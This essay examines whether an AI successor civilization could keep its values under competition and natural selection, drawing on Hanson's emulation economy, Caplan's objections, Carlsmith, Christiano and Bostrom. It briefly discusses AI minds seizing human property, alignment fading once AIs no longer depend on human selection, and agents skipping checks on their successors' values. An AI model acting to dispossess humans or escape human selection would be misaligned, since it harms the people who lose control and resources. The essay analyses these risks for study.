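# Whether an AI successor civilization could keep its values under competition and natural selection

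## How competition can change what a civilization values

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds could one day replace humanity as the main holders of power and resources. These might be AI systems like those companies now train, or other digital minds, and a society of them is called a successor civilization. Some people think any such handover would be a catastrophe, while others think it could be acceptable, or even good, on the right terms. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have long argued about what those terms would be.

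One proposed condition for a handover to AI successors, the stability requirement, is that the successor civilization can keep its values while its members compete. Suppose the first successors are conscious, kind and happy in their work. Kindness and happiness take time and energy. If other members of the society devote none to them and grow a little faster as a result, those members will make up more of the society every year. Eventually kindness and happiness may all but vanish, though hardly anyone chose that outcome. A civilization that loses its good values this way is a poor successor.

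Competition could cause value erosion, in which countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values spread because they outcompete the rest. *Value erosion*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this definition from Dafoe (2020).

The effects of competition depend heavily on which traits win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which looks at the problems that explosive AI-driven growth would bring, credits non-coercive competition with much of human progress, because rival firms drive down costs and rivalry in science and culture tends to favour ideas that are true or useful. It also warns that competitive pressure may encourage societies to gradually hand functions over to AI systems in a way that erodes important values.

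### Selection and drift

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population will change.

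Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't depend on biology, so they apply to digital minds too. For inheritance, he required only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he said that culture could provide it as well as genes. A program that copies itself easily meets this condition. A company that trains each new system on the behavior of the previous one also meets it, though more loosely.

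Lewontin also argued that selection doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, the strain that divides faster will still become a larger share of the total. A rich successor civilization with room to expand would therefore be subject to selection from the start, though its wealth may delay scarcity.

The conditions for natural selection do not guarantee that one type takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that a population can meet them and still settle into a lasting mixture, for instance when each type does better the rarer it is. Darwin used selection to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower indefinitely. The difference encourages crossing between the two forms, which benefits the plants. A value could survive in the same way if its holders did something that the rest of society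 needed and could not easily replace, but this would protect only the values that happen to be useful in that way.

Values can also change by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* describes one influential way to distinguish selection from drift. In selection, inherited differences between members of a population help cause their unequal success, while in drift those differences are irrelevant to it. Drift is usually illustrated with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not. If each handful sets the mix for the next urn, the mix will change at random and a colour may disappear, even though no colour was easier to grab.

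Drift and selection call for different precautions. A large population and good record-keeping are a decent defence against drift. In the standard models, the chance that a neutral type eventually takes over the population equals its starting share, so a value that 99 percent of members hold will probably survive drift. If selection favours a rival value, a 99 percent majority only delays the loss.

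*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems do not face the dangerous kind of selection that animals did. Animals had to compete for resources, so they evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and keep others away from it. AI systems are instead selected by people, who keep the ones that satisfy their users. On this account, we should expect AI systems to flatter people but not to have an urge to dominate.

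The argument from usefulness seems fair as long as humans do the selecting. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines what happens when they no longer do. For now, people have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and copied, and they can use it to reward good behaviour. Once AI systems can sustain their growth without human help, the advantage of behaving well can fade, and alignment (the fit between what the systems do and what people want) can disappear with it. Human vigilance may also weaken, because favouring well-behaved systems burdens only the people who do it but benefits everyone, so selection among humans favours those who leave the job to others. A successor civilization is, by definition, mostly free of human selection, so the argument from usefulness gives little reason to expect it to keep the values it starts with.

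### The arithmetic of a small cost

How fast would a costly value disappear? Let members who lack it multiply by some factor *G* in each period, and let those who hold it multiply by *G*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of growth that the value costs them. Now take the odds, meaning the number of holders divided by the number of everyone else. The factor *G* cancels out, and the odds shrink by (1 − *c*) every period:

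odds after *n* periods = starting odds × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Geneticists use the same rule for genes. *Disentangling Signatures of Selection Before and After European Colonization in Latin Americans* gives a gene variant's share after one generation as (1 + *s*)*p* / (1 + *sp*), where *p* is its current share and *s* is its advantage. This is the same as multiplying the variant's odds by (1 + *s*). A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage *c* corresponds to a variant with *s* = −*c*.

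If 99 percent of a civilization holds the value at the outset, and the holders' growth factor each period is 1 percent lower than everyone else's, the ratio of holders to non-holders starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 1 percent per period. For the holders to fall to 1 percent of the civilization, the ratio must reach 1 to 99, a reduction by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 914 periods, which is 76 years if a period is a month.

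The decline is slow at first. After 20 years, roughly 90 percent of members still hold the value, and an observer could easily conclude that little was wrong. The share falls to 50 percent after 38 years and is below 7 percent by year 60.

| Cost of the value per period | Periods to fall from 99% to 1% | If a period is a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87 | 7 years |
| 1 percent | 914 | 76 years |
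| 0.1 percent | 9,186 | 765 years |
| one millionth | 9.2 million | 766,000 years |
| one trillionth | 9.2 trillion | 766 billion years |

The time in the bottom row is more than fifty times the present age of the universe. When *c* is small, the collapse is complete once *c* multiplied by the number of periods reaches about 9.2. If the competition ends when that product is only 0.1, the holders' share falls from 99 percent to 98.9 percent. The effect of a disadvantage therefore depends on how large it is and how long the competition lasts.

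The formula's *c* is a fraction of the whole growth factor, so a value that lowers the growth *rate* by 1 percent can have a *c* far below 1 percent. In an economy that grows 3 percent a year, the value's holders would grow 2.97 percent a year, and their share would take around 31,500 years to fall from 99 percent to 1 percent. The formula also assumes that *c* never changes, that children always keep their parents' values and that nobody converts anyone else. Any of these assumptions could fail in either direction, making the decline faster or slower.

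The number of members who hold a value can grow even as their share of the population falls. In the 76-year example, if the number of members without the value grows by 2 percent a month, the number of holders grows by just under 1 percent a month and ends up over seven thousand times as large. Someone who cares about the total number of happy lives might call that a success. But when resources run out, or when the majority can outvote or dispossess the rest, holders who make up only 1 percent of the population are in a bad position.

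### Losing as workers and losing as values

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents love. The children can be safe even though they would make poor guards. People often overlook this distinction when they treat competition from AI as a worry about jobs and conclude that the future will not be ours because AI will outwork us.

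Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will, in the long run, be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. But human values could still direct the machines that do the work. The machines would earn, build and defend, and people would spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. Likewise, the members of a successor civilization could keep their leisure and friendships without being the best possible workers, provided that the best workers serve them.

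A lot depends on that proviso. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes scenarios in which governments, economies and cultures need human participation less and less to function, and owners may not stay owners once nobody needs them. Developers would also have to get powerful AI to pursue the intended goals, and researchers call the extra burden of doing so an alignment tax. Carlsmith argues that another burden could remain even if engineers eliminated this one, because the values themselves may be a handicap. Where lying gives an advantage, an agent that refuses to lie is worse off than a liar, however perfectly its makers instilled the refusal.

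### Two ways for good values to lose

Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of competition tend to conflate. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would have been under some agreement available to them. Arms races are the standard case. Suppose two powers have 100 units of wealth each, and both spend 40 on weapons out of fear of the other. Their odds against each other don't change, so the share formula gives the same result as before, but they have used up 80 units that could have gone to something better.

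Both powers would prefer smaller arsenals, so they need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. Technology might help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI delegates that negotiate on behalf of rivals, output the agreed deal and then forget everything else they learned, so that neither side has to fear revealing its secrets. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about many negative-sum problems because nobody wants the waste they cause.

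The other problem arises when good values are a real disadvantage in competition. In this case, one party is content to keep competing and would gain nothing from stopping. The clearest example is a power maximizer, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake. Better diplomacy cannot persuade such an agent to end an arms race, because it does not want the race to end. The remaining remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or growing, which requires somebody with the power to stop them. One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether every party would sign a treaty that it knew the others would keep.

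Whether good values put an agent at a real disadvantage in competition is disputed. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so need not fall behind. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), took the phrase from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the first player need not lose, because any winning strategy available to the second player would also be available to the first. In the standard example, an agent that wants happy minds competes with one that wants paperclips. Both need energy, matter and security and can get them by the same means, so they differ only at the end, when each builds what it wants.

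The assumption is surely false if it is meant to cover every conceivable set of values. An agent that cares only about cracking one enormous code, for example, will have to spend its computing power on that code, so it will behave differently from other agents from the start. Carlsmith suggests starting instead from a best guess at one's own values and asking whether an agent with those values would be at a disadvantage against a rival that is likely to exist. He thinks it may well be, because scruples and the need to protect people constrain a decent agent but not a ruthless one.

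### Compete now, spend later

The strategy-stealing assumption depends on agents being patient. An agent that values leisure can keep up with one that values work if it is far-sighted enough to work just as hard while the competition lasts and rest afterwards. Otherwise, the agent that values work will probably win by accumulating more. If every agent could wait in this way, competition would determine how they behaved in the meantime but not what they ultimately valued, so the values present at the start would still govern once the competition ended.

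An agent that postpones its pleasures for a thousand years depends on its future self, or the successors who manage its resources by then, still wanting what it wants now. Fast growth will require many redesigns, and the agent must check each time that the new version has kept the old one's values. A rival that cares little what its successors want, as long as they are powerful, can skip these checks and adopt every improvement first. Similar recklessness has sometimes succeeded in human history. Some colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, then spread their founders' language and institutions much further than the founders could have done alone.

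Digital minds can compare redundant copies of their software and correct the errors, so they can copy a statement of their goals far more precisely than any animal lineage could. Preserving those goals through a redesign is harder. Error correction works best if a mind keeps its goals in a separate part that engineers can leave unchanged while they replace everything around it, and present AI systems have no such part. Even if they had one, a new mind with new concepts might interpret the same statement of goals differently and act differently as a result.

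However, an agent that doesn't care what its successors are like will tend to leave fewer successors that resemble it, and its indifference may be among the traits that get lost. Competition therefore works against both too little care and too much, and the agents that spread furthest may be those that put some effort into keeping their successors loyal but stop well short of perfection. The right amount of effort probably varies. Where the first to arrive can claim fresh resources, speed matters more and checking matters less. A singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could end outside competition and take its time, but its own departments and copies might keep competing with one another.

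Patience changes what *c* measures in the formula. The patient lovers of leisure put off their leisure until after the contest, so *c* includes only the growth lost to staying loyal to that goal. If loyalty checks use up 1 percent of growth a month, their share still falls from 99 percent to 1 percent in 76 years, even though they have taken no leisure. If the checks use up a trillionth, no imaginable contest will last long enough for the loss to matter. Nobody has measured this loss, because nobody has yet built a mind that redesigns itself over many generations.

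## An economy of copied minds at subsistence wages

The economist Robin Hanson has spent decades studying one version of a successor civilization. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run the copy on a computer before anyone understood intelligence well enough to write it from scratch. Such a copy, called an emulation, behaves like the original person and has that person's skills, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it again. Hanson expanded the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about the society that emulations, or "ems", would form.

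Hanson expects a Malthusian economy, in which population grows until the typical member earns only enough to survive. Most humans lived that way until a few centuries ago, when output began to grow faster than population and incomes rose. A child takes about twenty years to reach working age, but an emulation can start work at once, so the population could grow as fast as factories made computers and somebody paid for them. Hanson thinks this would make Darwinian selection of values a powerful force in history again.

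### How copying drives wages down

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is indifferent to whether more copies of her exist. A lender offers to buy the hardware for a copy, who will repay the loan out of her fees. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what is left after repayments. As long as fees stay high enough for that, she has reason to agree again, and each new copy pushes fees down a little. A few emulations who reason like this are enough to bring the profession's pay down to roughly the lowest wage that any of them will accept. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs, and many of those still working are copies of the same lawyer.

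Wages would stay above subsistence a little longer in professions that no emulation had trained for. If the pay was good enough, someone would lend an emulation the money to learn the profession and copy it once it was trained.

Wages stop falling when emulations refuse to make copies at the going wage, or when a lower wage would no longer pay for the hardware. Hanson doubts that refusal would hold for long, because only the emulations that accept the wage multiply. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to accept it and that they don't band together to keep wages up. He states both assumptions in a passage of his book that Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and friendly critic, reproduced on Econlib.

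*The Age of Em* estimates that once 1,000 humans have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one human. In 1994, Hanson had thought work might be even more concentrated, with billions of copies of the first few dozen people filling almost every job.

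The economy doubles every few weeks, because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. The era lasts only a year or two on the calendar, but a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so the inhabitants would experience it as a millennium or more.

### Eleven weeks to subsistence

Wages can fall this way without such extreme economic growth. Suppose a society of emulations starts out rich, with an average income of 1,000 times subsistence. Output grows tenfold a year, far faster than any economy in history, and the number of copies doubles every week. After *n* weeks, average income as a multiple of subsistence is

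1,000 × 10^(*n*/52) ÷ 2^*n*

| Week | Minds (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Income (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.2 | 75 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Income reaches subsistence after 10.6 weeks, when there are about 1,600 times as many minds sharing 1.6 times as much output. Greater initial wealth delays this surprisingly little. If income began at a million times subsistence, the fall would take 21 weeks. With the original starting income but output doubling every month, roughly Hanson's own figure, it would take 13 weeks.

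Near-universal restraint doesn't help much either. If only one mind in a million makes copies, and all its copies do the same, that lineage makes up half the population after 20 weeks, and average income reaches subsistence after 32.

The obvious remedy, a guaranteed income, would soon become unaffordable as minds multiplied. Suppose the government promises every mind ten times subsistence. This costs 1 percent of output in week 0 and all of it soon after week 7. Cutting the promise to twice subsistence delays that point by about two and a half weeks. The guarantee also removes the one natural limit on copying, which is that lenders stop paying for copies who cannot earn their keep. Every copy now brings in an income whether or not it has work, so the government is in effect paying people to copy themselves.

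Hanson's 1994 essay proposed taxing uploads and copies to fund payments to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He conceded in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Any scheme that pays each original person rather than each mind has the same problem. People who never copy themselves keep a whole stipend and stay comfortable, while a lineage of a million copies splits one stipend a million ways. Most minds belong to the big lineages and remain poor. A guarantee that covers every mind requires a limit on copying, which Hanson thinks would need strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance.

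### Who gets copied

Lenders in this economy look for capable people who will work hard for little, because they are likely to repay. Hanson concluded in 1994 that the dominant values would soon be those of the few early emulations with the most extreme attitudes, who value life even when it is hard or short. He also expected selection to change how minds regard death. Suppose a copy has a small chance of a big success and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Someone who sees losing the hardware as much like forgetting a drunken party will make the copy, and over many such bets will leave more copies than someone who sees it as dying and declines.

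In Hanson's account, selection favours the minds that earn the highest long-run return on everything they invest in, including new skills and rest. Minds that copy themselves for pleasure become numerous for a while and then go broke. Leisure survives to the extent that it improves work. Children would mostly disappear, because raising them costs a lot and copying a trained adult is cheap.

*The Age of Em* describes the minds that win out as smart, conscientious, agreeable workaholics who tend to be married and religious and to get up early. They care more than we do about honour, order and hierarchy, and less about travel, variety and leisure. Hanson thinks they would probably keep all the major human capacities but might be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting.

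In a year or two, selection could remove only values that greatly slow their holders' growth. If the economy doubles monthly, two years contain only 24 doublings. By the share formula, a value would have to cut its holders' monthly growth factor by about a third to fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in that time. A mild fondness for music would slow growth far less than that and would easily outlast the era. The rapid change that Hanson describes depends instead on the choice of whom to scan and copy. An employer who picks one applicant out of thousands and runs a million copies of her can replace a workforce's values in an afternoon. The people who make those first choices therefore have a lot of influence over which values the civilization starts with.

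### Whether a life at subsistence is a good one

Hanson does not consider this world a tragedy. A subsistence income pays for whatever a mind needs to keep running, and an emulation needs no food or medicine. Poor emulations can avoid hunger, pain and sickness, and spend their free time in spectacularly beautiful virtual surroundings, and their poverty brings little shame because almost everyone is poor. In his book, he adds that productive people tend to be happier, and that the emulation world does well by the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find life worth living. In 1994 he compared emulations who copy themselves to parents, who accept the expense of children and give up a life of rich leisure.

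The comparison with parents is fair, and in one respect it understates his case, because a copy begins life with the mind that agreed to the arrangement. However, the economy selects minds that will accept a hard life, which makes their contentment less reassuring. They would give the same cheerful reports whether the work was good for them or they merely didn't mind it. This hardly matters if a good life is one that satisfies the person living it, in which case emulations are doing well, provided they are conscious. But if a good life also requires leisure or love, an emulation that is content to work almost all the time may be missing a lot.

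Others consider much the same future a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Hanson quotes in *Caplan Debate Status*, agrees with Hanson that we live in a "dream time", unusually sheltered from competition, in which art, philosophy and love can flourish. Alexander expects new technology to keep creating chances to sacrifice such things for a competitive edge, and doubts that people will coordinate well enough to refuse.

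Part of this disagreement is about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose the society in the example starts with a million minds, each with a life worth 100 on a scale where zero is a life no better than none. When income reaches subsistence, there are 1.6 billion minds, each with a life worth 1. The total has risen from 100 million to 1.6 billion while the average has fallen from 100 to 1, so people who judge by the total should call this a great improvement and people who judge by the average should call it a disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that enough barely good lives would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers avoid it by saying that a life adds value only above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, each life worth 1 counts as a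 loss of 4, and the new society has a total value of minus 6.4 billion.

The total is also very sensitive to how good the lives are. If each is worth −1 instead of 1, the total falls from 1.6 billion to −1.6 billion. With so many lives close to zero in value, a small mistake about what a working day feels like can outweigh everything else.

Even someone who cares only about total well-being has reason to want copying to stop before income falls to subsistence. Suppose output is fixed, a life at subsistence is worth exactly zero, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Total well-being is then greatest when each mind has about 2.7 times subsistence income. Further copying reduces the total, which falls to zero at subsistence. Competition pushes copying past the best point because whoever makes a copy doesn't bear the loss of income to everyone else. To defend the final outcome by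 its total well-being, Hanson needs life at subsistence to be worth well above zero, so his argument depends on his points about comfort and painlessness.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan admires Hanson but disliked much of the book. In a list of ten objections on Econlib, he attacked its account of life at subsistence, asking why employers who can create and delete workers at will wouldn't use pain and the threat of death to make them work harder. In his short summary, also on Econlib (2016), he described the lives of emulations, if they are conscious, as "hard, if not hellish".

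Hanson replied that slavery has been the exception in history, even where competition was strong. He argued that research on motivation finds threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour, and that emulations should be compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody would try to improve by torture. In the book, he adds that when free workers earn barely more than their hardware costs, enslaving them would bring in almost no extra profit.

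In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answered that this research covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He also argued that slave owners have often held back from harsh punishment because they could not tell laziness from inability, but that an owner could tell by comparing a million copies of the same person. This seems to me his strongest point. Hanson's argument about profits doesn't answer it, because an owner who can frighten a slave into working harder gets work that a free worker would not supply.

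Caplan also thinks Hanson is wrong about who would be copied. He expects employers to choose the most robot-like humans, humble people with hardly any private life, so the book's chapters on love and religion would apply to almost no emulations. Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because neither most people nor the law would regard them as human. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the research on slavery and found no support for this prediction. He also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would need to expect decent treatment, unless somebody scanned them by force. This would protect later copies less than the first generation.

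The two economists were furthest apart on growth. Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and listed obstacles from zoning to scarce natural resources. Hanson answered that similar doubts would have ruled out farming and industry, each of which raised growth more than fiftyfold. So far the evidence favours caution. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cited a projection from past trends that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, remarks that the wider economy seems almost unchanged despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. Even if Caplan is right about growth, wages could still fall to subsistence. Slower growth in output brings subsistence sooner, unless the same bottlenecks also slow the supply of hardware for copies.

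Finally, Caplan worried that emulations might seize humans' property. Humans would own most of the wealth and do none of the work, while emulations lived through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the property, the risk would be around 40 percent a year. Hanson, who had called a peaceful retirement for humans "a reasonable hope", replied that he had never guaranteed it.

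### What full automation does to human wages

Most of the recent economic work is about human wages, not the wages of copies, and much of it is fairly optimistic about the near future. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation in twelve industrialized countries should raise wages even as workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include an extreme scenario for 2030 in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In that scenario, the economy grows 15 percent a year, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

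These results concern economies that still need people. An emulation is by design a nearly perfect substitute for a human worker, so estimates from the present economy are of little use in predicting its effects. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the approach to full automation. In this model, labour income depends heavily on whether the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks faster than technology makes people more productive at the tasks that remain. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages either level off or grow without limit, depending on whether a measure of substitutability exceeds a threshold.

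In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett guessed, without using a model, that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He expects innovation to hold wages up for a time, but thinks it must eventually slow, because productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A growing population of AIs would then compete for fixed supplies of land and energy. Human wages used to have a floor, because workers starved below it and labour became scarce. Machines that run on less energy than a human body would remove that floor. Barnett adds that people could still live well on investments, welfare or charity.

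The economist Philip Trammell set out two assumptions that determine whether wages fall. The first concerns returns to scale, or whether doubling all the workers and machines would double output. The second is whether machines replace workers perfectly or still complement them a little. If machines become abundant and the technology that makes human labour more productive stops improving, wages change as follows:

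| If workers and machines both double, output | Machines still complement workers a little | Machines replace workers perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Trammell thinks the middle row is about right for the present economy, since natural resources account for a small share of costs. Barnett's long-run argument belongs in the top row, and so does Hanson's growth model, which assumed both diminishing returns and machines that could fully replace labour. Trammell adds that wages can fall towards zero even in the middle row if investors move their money from tools that help workers to machines that work alone.

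In Hanson's growth model, human wages rise with the economy if customers keep paying for services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of being served by a real person. In one of his calculations, such work keeps a 5 percent share of output, and the economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, while labour's share of the economy goes to zero. Those wages could still be high. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages are higher after full automation if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

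An emulation's cost of living is the cost of the computing power needed to do a person's work. A wage that just covers this cost may make a human rich, because food costs far less, but a copy would spend all of it on hardware. Whenever wages rise above that cost, someone can profit by running another copy, so most copies would stay at subsistence even under conditions that raise human wages.

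## Productive minds with nobody there to benefit

The emulations in Hanson's forecast work almost all the time, but they still marry, pray and enjoy a good view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that competition would leave them even that much. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described one future in which minds give up consciousness to stay competitive, and another in which they keep it but only work. He offered these as possibilities, not predictions, to weaken what he called the Panglossian view that evolution has produced good things so far and will therefore continue to.

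### Outsourcing a mind

The first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins with emulations much like Hanson's. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules, parts that each do one job, and to connect modules from different minds. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An emulation then has little reason to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts. It also rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hires an executive module, which scans its goals and runs its affairs better than it could itself. Emulations that prefer to do these things for themselves are less efficient, so they gradually lose ground.

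Bostrom refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why firms do some jobs themselves and pay outside suppliers for others. Roughly, a firm buys from outside when the saving exceeds the trouble of dealing with a supplier. Suppose a mind can do a calculation for 10 units of computing power and a specialist module can do it for 2. The mind should use the module if posing the problem and checking the answer takes another 5 units, for a total of 7, but not if it takes another 9, for a total of 11.

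Humans find it very hard to combine abilities from different brains, because brains can communicate only through speech, writing and gesture. Each of us therefore carries a full set of abilities. Digital minds could copy the best module as often as they liked, send signals at high bandwidth between parts of different minds, and use designs that biological neurons cannot run. The human bundle of abilities may be the best design only under the constraints of human brains, and there may be no niche for it once those constraints are gone.

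Bostrom concedes that the economics could favour whole minds. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module shaped to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Common standards would then not work. The most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on this.

Even complete outsourcing might not remove consciousness. A brain's parts are presumably unconscious on their own too, and a network of rented modules might be conscious as a whole. Bostrom argues that such a network could be worth nothing in itself, since few people think that a multinational corporation feels anything beyond what its staff feel, or that a surgeon wrongs anybody by removing a piece of brain that causes seizures. But the members of a corporation communicate slowly, while the modules in his scenario might exchange signals as fast as the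 parts of one brain. The fast communication that makes outsourcing cheap also makes the network more like a brain.

The scenario also requires the original emulation to disappear. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it, and on that distinction an emulation could hand over all its work and remain as the person the modules work for. Running that person takes resources, so rivals without one would grow a little faster. The emulation could reduce its use of resources to almost nothing by pausing itself until the competition was over. But it would then depend on the executive module to wake it, and modules that never used resources to wake an owner would also have a small advantage.

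### Work without play

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious. Bostrom lists things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, dancing, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. Our taste for them was adaptive in the past, and he asks why we are confident that it will remain so. The fittest worker might spend its whole existence on drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

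In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether such a worker would suffer. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine how we would feel in the worker's place, because engineers could adjust a digital mind's mood as they pleased. The owners of capital would choose the mood that brought the best return. An owner could presumably run a thousand copies of a worker, each in a different mood, and keep the most productive one.

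Nobody knows which mood competition would favor in emulated workers. If it is joyful eagerness, Bostrom says, the emulation economy could be close to paradise, but it might instead be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He pictures a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, 49 years away, will be its death. Most people in surveys call themselves quite happy or very happy, but that shows at best that moderate happiness suited our ancestors. Hanson observes that productive people tend to be happier, but this evidence has the same weakness because it comes from minds whose moods nobody could set directly.

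Pleasure and pain might also vanish together, because a complex artificial agent may work better with an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, than with rewards that feel good or bad. This would be better than the treadmill but much worse than joyful eagerness.

### A Disneyland without children

The same chapter then describes a workforce that is not conscious at all. *Superintelligence* relies less on emulations here than the 2004 essay did. Emulations might lose their human form through successive enhancements, but engineers might also build AI from scratch that never resembled a human mind. Bostrom called the result an uninhabited society in 2004, and in the book he compared it to a Disneyland without children.

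Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a society with economic miracles and astonishing technology but nobody there to benefit. Sources quote his phrase for it differently. Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) has "A Disneyland with no children", citing page 173, while SuperSummary's study guide, *Superintelligence*, has "a Disneyland without children", citing page 212. The meaning is the same, and the page numbers evidently come from different printings.

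Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. In his view, the society would be worthless because its machines would feel nothing and have no welfare.

A society could reach this condition without anyone taking a mind apart. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes banks run by algorithms that lend to companies run by algorithms, which make goods for other such companies. They build mines, railways and robot factories, and perhaps eventually spaceships and armies. The economy shows all the usual signs of growth but has no final customer. People reach this point through a series of individually sensible business decisions that transfer both labour and ownership to software.

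In the 2014 essay, Alexander also suggested two ways that minds might return. An economy of mindless agents might, as a whole, come to sense threats and weigh policies, as an ant colony seems to. Or patterns in the trading might begin to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think, with the economy serving as their physics. The essay carries a warning that it ends in "total crackpottery". These possibilities are hard to rule out, but they would do little to meet the stability requirement, because the new minds would have no particular reason to share the values of the civilization they arose from.

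*Superintelligence 18*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson comparing people who recoil from strange descendants to parents who are tempted to disown a child. He says such parents should first study the child's life closely, and people who dislike a forecast should likewise try to see the new era as its typical residents would. This advice is good where residents have a point of view, but it can't settle whether an unconscious civilization is acceptable, because there would be no experience to imagine.

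### Why past progress is weak evidence

Evolution turned unconscious microbes into creatures with minds and language, and the past few centuries have brought longer lives and more freedom to enjoy them. Bostrom argues that this record doesn't show that competition favors good outcomes, because only survivors can look back on such a record. If life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, everyone able to study their own planet's history would still find an unbroken run of success. They would find the same run if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't infer from it how often life succeeds.

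This step depends on the disputed question of whether our own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Some philosophers hold that it is, and on their view our existence does favour the hopeful hypothesis. The argument also covers only events that observers needed in order to exist. This excludes the rise in living standards since 1800, because poor people can study history too.

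Bostrom instead attributes the recent gains to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions no longer match what would spread our genes. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would now donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly any man does, because people evolved a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, but no great desire for descendants as such. Many couples also have far fewer children than they could support.

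The mismatch helps make us rich, as Bostrom (2009) argued again. Because families are small and children take years to grow up, the population has grown more slowly than the economy, but neither condition is guaranteed to last. The 2004 essay cites the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women averaged nine children each according to a 1953 study. If a group with that birth rate began as one person in a thousand, kept all its children as members and lived among people who had just enough children to replace themselves, it would be a majority within five generations.

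Real groups lose members and change their customs, so this is not a forecast. But emulations would remove both limits at once and could end what Hanson and Alexander call our "dream time."

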